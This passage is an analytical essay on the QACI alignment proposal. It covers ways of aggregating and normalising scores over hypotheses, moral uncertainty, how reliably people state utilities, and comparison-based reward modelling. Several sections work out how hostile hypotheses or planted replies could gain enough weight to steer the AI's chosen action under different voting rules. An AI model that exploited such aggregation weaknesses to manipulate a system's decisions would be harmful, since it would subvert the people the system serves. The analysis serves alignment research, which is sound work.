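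One idea is to give extreme scores less weight. Suppose a person whose scores for A and B differ by g gets a weight of 1 − g. The third person, with a gap of 1, then has no influence. But if she scores A 0.25 and B 0.75, her gap and weight are both 0.5, so her influence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other two each have a gap of 0.1, so their combined influence is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and B still wins. The penalty limits how much she gains by exaggerating, but it would limit her influence just as much if she really cared that strongly.

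Leake also considers giving each scoring function a fixed budget of "votestuff" to divide among the actions. In the three-person example, a budget of one point changes nothing, because each person's scores already add up to 1. With many actions, the budget splits the vote. If the user thinks that 1,000 commands are equally good and all others are worthless, each good command gets 0.001 points from her, while a hostile hypothesis can assign its whole point to one bad command.

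Quadratic voting discourages concentrating votes like this, because casting v votes for one option uses v² points. The user's single point, split evenly across her 1,000 commands, gives each about 0.032 votes, while the hostile hypothesis still gets one vote for its top-ranked option.

| Rule | Weight hostile hypotheses need to win |
| --- | --- |
| Scores from 0 to 1, no budget | 50% |
| Quadratic voting | 3.1% |
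| Fixed budget | 0.1% |

So both budgets make this attack easier. The user could avoid the split by putting all her points on whichever good command comes first alphabetically. That works only if the good hypotheses return the same list, because even slightly different lists could start with different commands. Quadratic voting also works best when people can save points for other issues they care about more, but a one-shot AI makes only one decision.

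The fourth suggestion is Rose bargaining, from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. It deals mainly with threats. Suppose Alice builds a machine whose only use is to hurt Bob. Under some older bargaining rules, she gets a better deal because Bob will give something up to keep the machine switched off. Rose is meant to give both of them what they would have got if the machine had never existed. Leake and Persson consider using it instead of the average, so that hostile scoring functions would have less power to threaten the user's.

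Rose's result also doesn't depend on the scale each party uses to state its preferences, so a party gains nothing by stretching scores of 0.45 and 0.55 to 0 and 1. But Rose is unfinished. Diffractor wasn't sure that the formula was right and found that some conditional threats might still work against it. Some games also have several Rose solutions, with no settled way to choose between them.

### Giving everyone the same range

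Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 are within the bound but use only a tenth of the scale. *Range normalisation* rescales each person's scores so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. In the three-person example, the first two people's scores become 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins.

In economics, relative utilitarianism is the rule that stretches everyone's utilities in this way and then adds them up. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms. Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions, unless one person dictates the result. His condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires society's ranking of A and B to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly dropped the part of this condition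 that makes society ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies their revised list.

Adding a third option, C, shows what they gave up. Suppose the first two people think C is far worse than A or B, and the third puts C halfway between A and B.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
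| Third person | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

With only A and B available, A won by two to one. Adding C makes B win, although C comes last and nobody has changed her mind about A and B. Dhillon and Mertens accept this because the strength of a preference between two options shows only when people compare both with something else. Here, the comparison with C shows how little the first two people care about the difference between A and B. But the result then depends on who draws up the list of options, so someone who wants B to win has a reason to add a terrible one.

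The case for adding utilities comes from a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society prefers an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give everyone's scores equal weight by adding an axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. They measure the strength of a preference by probability. Suppose Ann values a switch from Q to P as much as a rise from 50% to 70% in her chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst. Her preference for P over Q then has strength 0.2. If Bob prefers Q to P with the same strength and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires society to be indifferent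 too. Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this leads to relative utilitarianism.

They judge that morally we should treat people as if everyone had the same capacity for wellbeing, even if their capacities differ. They don't claim to have discovered that Ann's 0.2 and Bob's 0.2 are equal amounts of wellbeing. A designer who gives everyone the same scale makes the same moral judgement, perhaps without noticing.

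People can still lie about their middle options. In the last example, the first two people could report that B is as bad as C, and A would win again. But the result can still be good when people lie. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies people who divide goods by this rule and may misreport their utilities. Some of the stable outcomes, where nobody gains by changing only their own report, are ones a market would produce if everyone started with equal income. This is encouraging for dividing goods, but less so for an AI that has to choose one command.

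### Giving everyone the same variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that giving sets of scores equal ranges doesn't give them equal influence. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants equally probable theories to have equal influence.

In the main example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the lie saves four lives, it moves the utilitarian score by about 4 in 20 billion, or 2 × 10^−10. The absolutist theory puts lying at one end of its scale and telling the truth at the other, a difference of 1. Even if her credence in the absolutist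 theory were only one in 100 million, it would outweigh the utilitarian theory, and Sophie would have to tell the murderer the truth.

Range normalisation sets each theory's scale using only its best and worst options. The absolutist sorts almost everything into forbidden and permitted, so an everyday choice can span the whole scale. On the utilitarian theory, differences between worlds that Sophie will never have to choose between take up nearly all of the scale.

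Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance of each theory's scores, which is their average squared distance from their mean. Suppose there are 100 actions. One theory scores half of them 1 and the other half 0, so its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5. Another scores one action 1, one action 0 and the other 98 close to 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.07. Equalising the variance makes every difference between scores in the second theory count about seven times as much as before, relative to the first.

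Their main argument is geometric. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. With two options, each theory is a point whose coordinates are its two scores, and theories that score both options equally lie on a diagonal line. A theory with scores of −4 and 1 is five times as far from the line as one with scores of 3 and 4, so giving them equal influence means multiplying the second theory's scores by five. With any number of options, straight-line distance leads to variance normalisation, while a distance based on the largest single difference leads back to range normalisation. They prefer variance partly because a separate argument from voting power also supports it.

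Some philosophers may object to the goal of treating theories fairly. It isn't clear that a theory can be treated unfairly in the way a person can, and if a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps its scores should reflect that.

Equal variance has a more practical drawback for QACI. It is almost the same as a quadratic budget, because both fix a sum of squares. With 10^48 commands and a user who likes 1,000 of them equally, hostile hypotheses would again need only about 3% of the weight. Normalised scores also don't fit a common interval, so the m/(1 − m) limit no longer holds. If the first of the two theories above keeps its scores of 0 and 1, the second's scores run from about −3 to 4. A rule that gives small concentrated groups more influence may suit moral theories that Sophie takes seriously, but it is dangerous when some of the groups are hostile.

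The result of equalising variance also depends on how one counts the options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about work done with the same three philosophers, compares how different methods handle duplicates. Suppose one scorer gives 1 only to command A, another gives 1 only to command B, and both give 0 to C. They have equal influence, so A and B tie. If we add eight copies of B that differ only by extra spaces, and both scorers give each copy the same score as B, equalising the variance gives the first scorer about a third more influence, and A wins. The copies don't affect range normalisation because they leave the best and worst scores unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by a prior probability, which could make each copy count for less, but someone has to choose the prior.

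The post concludes that range normalisation, which it calls the "dumbest" method, has the best formal properties. One commenter preferred to give a dollar the same value in every theory, so that remote best and worst cases couldn't determine everyday choices. This method fails for theories that place no value on money. Another commenter thought normalising by variance might be more practical, since one can estimate variance from a sample of actions without searching for the extremes.

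### Do bounds settle moral uncertainty?

In the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, the post's author claimed that "forcing utility bounds" solves the problem of uncertainty between moral theories. Bounds do prevent a theory from dominating a decision just because it assigns enormous utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a hypothetical "exponential utilitarianism" that multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than 3,000 digits, so without a bound this theory could determine the decision even if almost nobody believed it.

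However, a bound doesn't determine how theories' scores compare within it. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. If we assume that the two give the same scores to worlds with one person, total utilitarianism outweighs average utilitarianism in almost every real decision about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If we assume instead that they give the same scores to worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism outweighs total utilitarianism in almost every one. As long as population size has an upper limit, we can shrink both theories' scores by the same factor to fit between 0 and 1 without changing which theory outweighs the other. Stretching each theory's scores to the full range would settle the comparison, but Sophie's case shows what can go wrong.

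A commenter said that some moral theories are incompatible with maximising expected utility. The post's author replied that such theories are almost certainly wrong, because the author's own values satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But "almost certainly" still leaves these theories some probability, and including them in an average requires numbers that they may not have.

Suppose someone has 60% confidence in a theory that scores action A at 1, C at 0.7 and B at 0. They have 40% confidence in a second theory, which only ranks B above C and C above A. If we score that ranking as 1, 0.5 and 0, C has the highest weighted average, with 0.62 against 0.6 for A. If we use 1, 0.4 and 0 instead, C drops to 0.58 and A comes first. Both sets of scores lie between 0 and 1, and the second theory gives no reason to choose one set over the other.

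Leaving the theory out would amount to giving it no credence. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty (2020)* treats the problem as a vote, with theories as the voters. A vote can use rankings without inventing numbers for them, but a vote that uses only rankings would discard the strengths of preference that the first theory provides.

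## Can a person state such scores reliably?

There are about 10^301 possible 1,000-bit commands, far too many for a person to list a score for each. To report her scores directly, she must either give a number when asked about a particular action or write a rule that computes the score of any action, like the expression a QACI user returns. Even a rule needs some numbers from her, such as how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

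### How precise the scores must be

On a scale where a catastrophe scores 0 and the best possible result scores 1, an extra probability ε of catastrophe lowers an action's score from u to (1 − ε) × u, a drop of ε × u. Since u is at most 1, an extra one-in-a-million risk lowers the score by at most 0.000001. A person who answers in whole numbers from 0 to 100 can only report steps of 0.01 on this scale, which are ten thousand times as large. Even an extra one-in-200 chance of catastrophe may not change the answer, because it lowers a score of 0.7 to 0.6965, which still rounds to 70 out of 100.

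She could use more decimals, but writing 0.7000001 is no use unless she can tell it apart from 0.7000002. A rule helps more. Suppose she scores every action as

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × value if there is no catastrophe

and lets the AI's evidence supply the risk. If two actions have the same value, the safer one now scores higher even when her figure for that value is badly wrong, because the mistake affects both scores equally.

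The difficulty returns when the values differ. Suppose two results are both worth 0.70, but she scores one at 0.71. An AI using her rule will choose that one even if it carries up to 1.4% more risk of catastrophe, since 0.986 × 0.71 is slightly more than 0.70. Most people would consider scores accurate to within one point on a 100-point scale very good, but an error of that size can outweigh a risk that nobody would knowingly accept.

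### How health researchers ask for scores

Health researchers have asked people for such scores for decades. They usually put death at 0 and full health at 1, and use the scores to compare treatments. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 that used one or more of those three methods.

| Method | What the person states | Score |
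| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct rating | A mark m millimetres along a 100 mm line | m / 100 |
| Standard gamble | The largest risk of death, r, she would take for a cure | 1 − r |
| Time trade-off | The x years in full health that are as good as t years in her condition | x / t |

*Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* uses a 100 mm line from death to perfect health, on which patients mark their own health over the past week. This is quick but requires no trade-off, so a patient who marks 64 mm might not accept a 36% risk of death, or give up 36% of her remaining years, to be cured.

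The standard gamble is the lottery method of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, with full health and death as the possible outcomes. If a patient would accept at most a 10% risk of death for a cure, her condition scores 0.9.

The time trade-off replaces the risk with a shorter life. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration*, a review of research on an eye disease, gives the example of someone who expects to live 20 more years and would give up 10 of them to be well. Her score is 10/20, or 0.5. In the study *Deriving health state utilities for the numerical pain rating scale*, people compared ten years in a condition with shorter periods of full health, which increased in half-year steps. Each step changes the score by 0.05, so this method is five times coarser than the 100-point scale.

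### The methods measure different things

The same person could refuse any risk of death above 5% for a cure but give up three of her last ten years for one, which would score her condition at 0.95 by the standard gamble and 0.7 by the time trade-off. Neither answer has to be a mistake, since she may hate gambling with her life and care less about distant years. Studies that compare the methods usually find the highest scores with the standard gamble and the lowest with direct rating.

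Each conversion into a score relies on an assumption about how people decide. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* points out that the standard gamble assumes people maximise expected utility, which they systematically fail to do, and that many find probabilities hard to handle. The time trade-off assumes that a condition is equally bad however long it lasts, but someone might put up with severe pain for a month and find ten years of it unbearable.

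Researchers can shift the scores by changing the period people are asked to consider. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) had members of the British public score three descriptions of osteoarthritis with both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In the second phase, 101 people scored them over ten years and again over the rest of their expected lives. The scores tended to be lower over the longer period. The time trade-off should produce this result if people value distant years less, because the years they give up come at the end.

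Some conditions seem worse than death, so they can't be scored from 0 to 1. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, handled these by adding healthy years before the illness, which the person could give up. Suppose she compares ten healthy years followed by ten ill ones with a shorter life in full health. If she finds eight healthy years just as good as the twenty-year option, she would give up two healthy years to avoid the ten ill ones, so the condition scores −2/10, or −0.2. The study's 121 participants scored ten conditions, with averages from −0.104 to 0.946.

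Clamping would give the lowest of those conditions the same score as death. Rescaling so that the lowest condition scores 0 would raise death from 0 to about 0.09. Either is easy to do afterwards, but a person who has to score actions from 0 to 1 needs to know beforehand whether 0 means death or the worst possible outcome.

Small changes in procedure also affect the scores. *Time to tweak the TTO* (Versteegh, Attema and colleagues, 2013) compared putting the extra healthy years before the illness with putting them after it. Scores were lower when the healthy years came after, and the gap was larger over a longer period. *Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013), a review of such variants, concluded that researchers had not agreed on one version of the method and that scores from different versions can't be compared.

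### Do people give the same scores twice?

In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, young people scored imaginary health problems by all three methods and later repeated the survey. Between 68 and 83 of them, depending on the method, gave usable answers both times. The researchers measured agreement between the two surveys with Kendall's tau-a, which compares every pair of participants. It is the share of pairs in which the same person gave the higher score both times, minus the share in which the order switched. Full agreement gives 1 and chance gives about 0.

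The results were between 0.20 and 0.40 for all three methods. If there were no ties, 0.40 would mean that 70% of pairs kept their order and 30% switched. This is weak agreement, but when everyone gives a problem nearly the same score, even tiny changes reverse the order of many pairs and so lower the result.

Adults did better in *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*. They scored ways a pregnancy could go, both by marking a line and by time trade-off, and repeated the scoring 3 to 16 days later. Agreement between the two sessions was substantial for the line and moderate for the time trade-off. Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate, since someone who always marks the line ten points too high will give the same score each time.

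The obstetric study also shows where the differences between scores came from. The baby's health accounted for about half of the variation under both methods, so people were responding to something that matters. But the analysis left 17% of the variation on the line and 33% of the variation in the time trade-off unexplained. A further 14% in the time trade-off arose because patients, professionals and laypeople gave the baby's health different weight. On the line, that disagreement accounted for less than 1%, so a researcher who used only the line would have thought the groups agreed about how much the baby's health mattered.

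The macular degeneration review, however, describes reasonable agreement among the utility studies that one American research group published on the disease. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* also mentions a large survey in which respondents' age explained only 1–3% of the variation in time trade-off scores. Averages over many people can be steady enough to compare two treatments even if no single person's answer is.

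### Preference reversals

Errors that all run in the same direction are a bigger problem. In 1971 two psychologists built pairs of bets in which they expected people to prefer one bet and put a higher price on the other. One pair in Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked like this:

- The safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
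- The long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. If people have a single utility for each bet, they should ask a higher price for the one they would rather play.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. But 127 of them asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. They had felt as strongly about those choices as about the ones their prices matched.

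The students in this experiment never played the bets, so perhaps they didn't try very hard. For the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic trained 14 students one at a time, let them make each choice and set each price three times, and then played the bets for money. A roulette wheel generated an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, he played it. A student does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to him, because his price determines whether he sells but not how much he gets for the bet.

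The students still reversed. The table gives the rates for all three experiments, with a recent one for comparison.

| Experiment | People | After choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971, selling prices, bets not played | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, buying prices, bets not played | 66 | 51% | 27% |
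| 1971, selling prices, bets played | 14 | 56% | 11% |
| 2024, bets played | 325 | 27% | 23% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. A safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, while a long shot needs a lot. In the first experiment, people priced safe bets an average of 7 cents below their expected value and long shots an average of $3.56 above it. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature.

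The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this work, at least as applied to economics, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They varied the method in several ways, but the reversals persisted. According to *Preference Reversals* (2010), adding incentives to the 1970s experiments changed the overall rate of reversals very little.

The 2024 experiment in the table comes from López-Pérez and Spiegelman's *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*. They suspected that people reverse because they see both bets when choosing but only one when pricing, so a reminder of the other bet should reduce reversals. People who had to keep a written record of the bets and their answers reversed in 19% of pairs, compared with 14% for those who kept no record. A distracting task between the questions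 also made no clear difference, and people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking did not reverse less often.

The experiment's overall rate of reversals was low for this kind of research, and reversals were almost as common in one direction as in the other. People could say they liked both bets equally, which many earlier experiments didn't allow, and this may have removed some reversals. The payment rule also differed in using only the order of a person's two prices, so a price that was far too high cost the person nothing unless it put the bets in the wrong order.

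### The other items on the list

Scores also depend on what else a person is rating. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s that a rating is a compromise between two things: where an item lies between the extremes, and how many of the other items it beats. With equal weight on each,

rating = ½ × (distance above the lowest item ÷ the whole range) + ½ × (share of the other items it beats)

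Suppose five actions would save 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100 lives. The action that saves 30 is 30% of the way up the range and beats three of the other four, so its rating is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.75, or about 0.53. If the other four actions instead save 0, 80, 90 and 100 lives, the same action is still 30% of the way up the range but beats only one of them, so its rating falls to about 0.28.

The best and worst items are the same on both lists, so telling the person exactly what 0 and 1 mean doesn't remove the effect. If an AI asked for scores in batches, the answers would partly depend on how it had grouped the items. Applying a written rule avoids this, though the person may have chosen the numbers in the rule with a few particular examples in mind.

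People can also fail to respond to size when they see only one item. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. One group heard that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The survey also described each number as a small percentage of all the birds, so some people may have reasonably concluded that none of the three would matter much to the species.

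Flat answers like these are hard to interpret on a bounded scale. A person with a bounded utility function should see little difference between two enormous benefits near the top of her scale, but she would give the same answers if she hadn't taken in the numbers. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to ask about smaller amounts or show her both options together.

### Noise, or values made up on the spot?

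One possible explanation for the inconsistencies is that people have stable values but report them with random errors. Some examples fit this well. In a game described in Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the larger tray even though they understand that they will then get fewer treats, and nobody would conclude from this that they want fewer. Adults make random errors too. When people in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes* made each choice twice, they switched in 21% of the pairs.

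Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random errors could explain their results. They let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, and allowed one error rate for choices and another for prices. The first experiment gave these proportions:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safe bet | a = 0.085 | b = 0.425 |
| Chose the long shot | c = 0.031 | d = 0.459 |

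If the errors are random, the two error rates cancel out of the equations and leave

p × (1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)) ≈ 0.29

But p × (1 − p) is never more than 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no combination of a true preference and a pair of error rates can produce these answers. The other two experiments also gave impossible values, 0.315 and 0.270.

The experiment in which people chose twice supports the same conclusion. They picked the safe bet both times in 66% of the pairs and priced the long shot higher in 61%. These figures add up to 127%, so in at least 27% of the pairs people must have chosen the safe bet both times and still priced it lower.

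The rival explanation is that people often have no score in mind until someone asks, and then work one out by whatever method the question suggests. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for a version of this view, in which people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health. In their model, a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A score records the result of the weighing but not the reasons for it, so it's a poor guide to what she would say about a new kind of option.

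The two explanations are compatible, and Collins and James (2015) combine them to account for reversals. In their account, the kind of question affects the answer, and people also choose partly at random. Experiments on bets can show only a limited amount, because Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately made the bets in each pair almost equal in average payout. People don't waver like this over whether to be tortured. When values are unstable, it may often be because the options are close, and then it matters less which one the AI picks.

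I would still expect construction to cause trouble for a proposal like QACI, because the actions it has to score are so unfamiliar.

A user who has no settled view of a program that might run for centuries will have to form one when asked to "return a good scoring of actions". Different wordings of the request might lead her to different scores, and she would have no earlier opinion to check them against.

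### Values that may not fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. They call this a preferential gap.

One can test for a gap by improving one option slightly. Here A is the democratic country, B is the secure one, and A+ is A with an extra $100. She prefers A+ to A. If A and B were equally good, she should also prefer A+ to B, but she may still have no preference between them. No list of scores can represent this. If a lack of preference means equal scores, A and A+ must both have the same score as B, and therefore the same score as each other, although she prefers A+ to A.

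Her preferences violate the completeness axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. They suggest replacing single numbers with ranges or lists of separate scores. She might score A from 0.40 to 0.70, A+ from 0.41 to 0.71, and B from 0.50 to 0.60. Both ends of A+'s range are higher than A's, and B's range lies inside both of the others.

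An AI that must choose one action still needs a way to decide between A+ and B. Defenders of single scores can also reply that she may not know yet which country she prefers, and that she will have to live somewhere. But if she picks a number only because the form requires one, the AI will treat it as a real judgement about how freedom compares with security.

### What averaging, training and reflection can fix

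Suppose each report equals a person's true score plus a constant bias and a random error. If she gives n independent reports, the average squared error of their mean is

bias² + (variance of the random error) / n

Averaging reduces only the second term. If the typical random error is 0.1, it takes 100 reports to reduce it to 0.01, and 10 billion to reduce it to 0.000001. The reports must also be independent, which they aren't if she remembers her last answer. Repetition would not correct the students' overpricing of long shots, because nearly all their errors were in the same direction.

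Averaging over many people removes individual quirks but can't settle a disagreement between groups. In the obstetric study, patients, professionals and laypeople gave different weight to the baby's health when they traded years of life, so an average over all of them would depend on how many of each group the researchers recruited.

Practice can reduce some biases. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets repeatedly in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. By the fifth round, reversals no longer ran mainly in one direction. People who priced bets without an auction began with similar results but differed from the auction group by the fifth round, so repetition alone may not be enough. The bidders may have learned what the bets were worth to them, or they may have moved towards what other people were bidding. Nobody holds auctions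 for actions that an AI might take only once, so a person scoring them would get no comparable feedback.

Reflection works best on contradictions that someone has pointed out. After their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students whose prices had contradicted their choices. They explained the inconsistency and, if a student wouldn't change his answers, showed him how he could lose points because of it. Suppose he prices the long shot at 600 points and the safe bet at 380, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 600, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for 380. The student now has no bet and 220 fewer points, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

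Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing this trick. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt. The nine who changed their answers became more consistent, but they could have done so by changing either the choice or the price, so the new consistency doesn't show which original answer was wrong. The interviewers were also pressing them to change.

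A QACI user could reflect for far longer than these students did and use programs to search her answers for contradictions. That should catch arithmetic mistakes, forgotten consequences and many reversals. But she still could not find out how much freedom is worth in units of security if she has no answer to discover, and a longer chain of reflection gives her more chances to settle on one by accident.

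## Is it better to ask for comparisons than for numbers?

Leake worried that a QACI user might not know what number to give an action. As a possible fix, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests asking the user to choose between two actions instead. The definition would do this for every pair of actions, in both orders. Her answers would count as a real signal only if she chose the same action both times.

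Comparing A and B in both orders protects against some of the search's mistakes. If the search picks up stray data that always amounts to "the first one", the error favours A in one order and B in the other, so it cancels out. But a planted reply that names B in both orders still passes the check.

Comparisons also make it harder for a hostile minority of hypotheses to win. If each hypothesis only votes for A or B, hostile hypotheses need half the weight to win, however mild the user's preference is. But the vote ignores how much is at stake, so hypotheses with 51% of the weight and a trivial preference for A would beat hypotheses with 49% that predict A will be a disaster.

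A thousand actions form 499,500 pairs, and 10^48 commands form about 5 × 10^95 pairs. A real person could find the best of a thousand actions with a knockout tournament of 999 comparisons, as long as her choices never form a cycle. Cycles can arise even if every hypothesis is consistent. Suppose three hypotheses have equal weight and rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the winner of a tournament depends on which two actions meet first. Leake and Persson didn't adopt the pairwise repair in their later definition, which requires a scoring function.

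### How choices become scores

Developers of language models already turn choices into scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate *reward model* learns to score answers in a way that fits these choices, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

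P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If they are equal, people should choose each answer half the time. Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If people choose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% share gives a difference of 2.20 and a 99% share gives 4.60. These differences add, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should score 2.20 more than C and beat it 90% of the time. The model can't represent a cycle, and it would give the three actions in the example above the same score.

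The sizes of these differences depend on the model's assumption that people waver more when two answers are closer in value, but people can also be sure about a trivial difference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares removing an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair of answers, so they don't show how often people would choose each.

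Even perfectly known frequencies don't settle the spacing. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, discuss a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility:

P(A beats B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

A 75% share now means A is worth three times as much as B. Suppose a distracted walker chooses "free and dry" over "encumbered and dry" 75% of the time, and "encumbered and dry" over "wet" 75% of the time.

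| Outcome | Usual version | Rescaled to 0–1 | Proportional version | Rescaled to 0–1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free and dry | 2.20 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Encumbered and dry | 1.10 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Wet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a 0.6 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected score of 0.4 on both rescaled lists. Taking it has an expected score of 0.5 on one list and 0.25 on the other. So taking it is better on the first list and worse on the second, even though both lists fit her choices equally well.

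*ResponseRank* (2025) defends the usual practice by arguing that RLHF often picks up the strength of preferences indirectly, and it treats the method's practical success as a sign of this. The argument is plausible for everyday differences in quality, where closer answers probably divide people more, but less plausible for catastrophes, because people's choices become almost unanimous long before the stakes are that high.

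### The missing zero

Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons don't determine a zero point. Someone who prefers A to B may think both are terrible. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) therefore let annotators answer that neither response was valid, but left those answers out of the final data.

The missing zero matters little when an AI has to choose something. If one option is to halt without running a command, the user can compare every command with halting. The missing zero also doesn't affect how QACI's average over hypotheses ranks actions, because adding a constant to one scoring function changes every action's average by the same amount.

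The unit of the scale matters more. If QACI used the Bradley-Terry model for each hypothesis separately, a user who always gave the same answer would produce larger score differences than one whose answers varied. Planted replies can be perfectly consistent, so they would produce the largest differences the scale allows.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same order. They had people rate answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time, on a scale from 1 to 7. They separately collected comparisons of the same answers, with "equal" as a third option. To compare the two formats, they counted the answer with the higher rating as the winner and equal ratings as a tie.

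| Result for 500 pairs judged by people | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involved a tie, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Two unrelated sets of judgements with the same proportions of wins and ties would match about 33% of the time, so an agreement rate of 40.6% is only slightly better than chance.

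The format only partly explains why ratings and comparisons disagreed. People also disagreed with each other when they used the same format. On average, a person's rating differed from the rounded mean of three other people's ratings by 1.08 points, which is 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. When ratings and comparisons disagreed about a pair, the two items also tended to be close in quality.

Bansal and colleagues also collected judgements from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used the same safeguard as Leake, showing the model each pair in both orders and recording a tie if its choice flipped. Its comparisons were ties 47% of the time and matched its own ratings 42% of the time.

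Wang and colleagues found a much closer match. Their annotators saw two answers together, rated each on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This must be partly because the annotators compared the answers just after rating them and could keep their judgements consistent. The researchers also averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair, which removes much of the noise.

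Even so, the five-point scale lost information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A finer scale might have captured some of these preferences, but a comparison captures them without asking annotators to decide whether an answer deserves 3.2 or 3.3.

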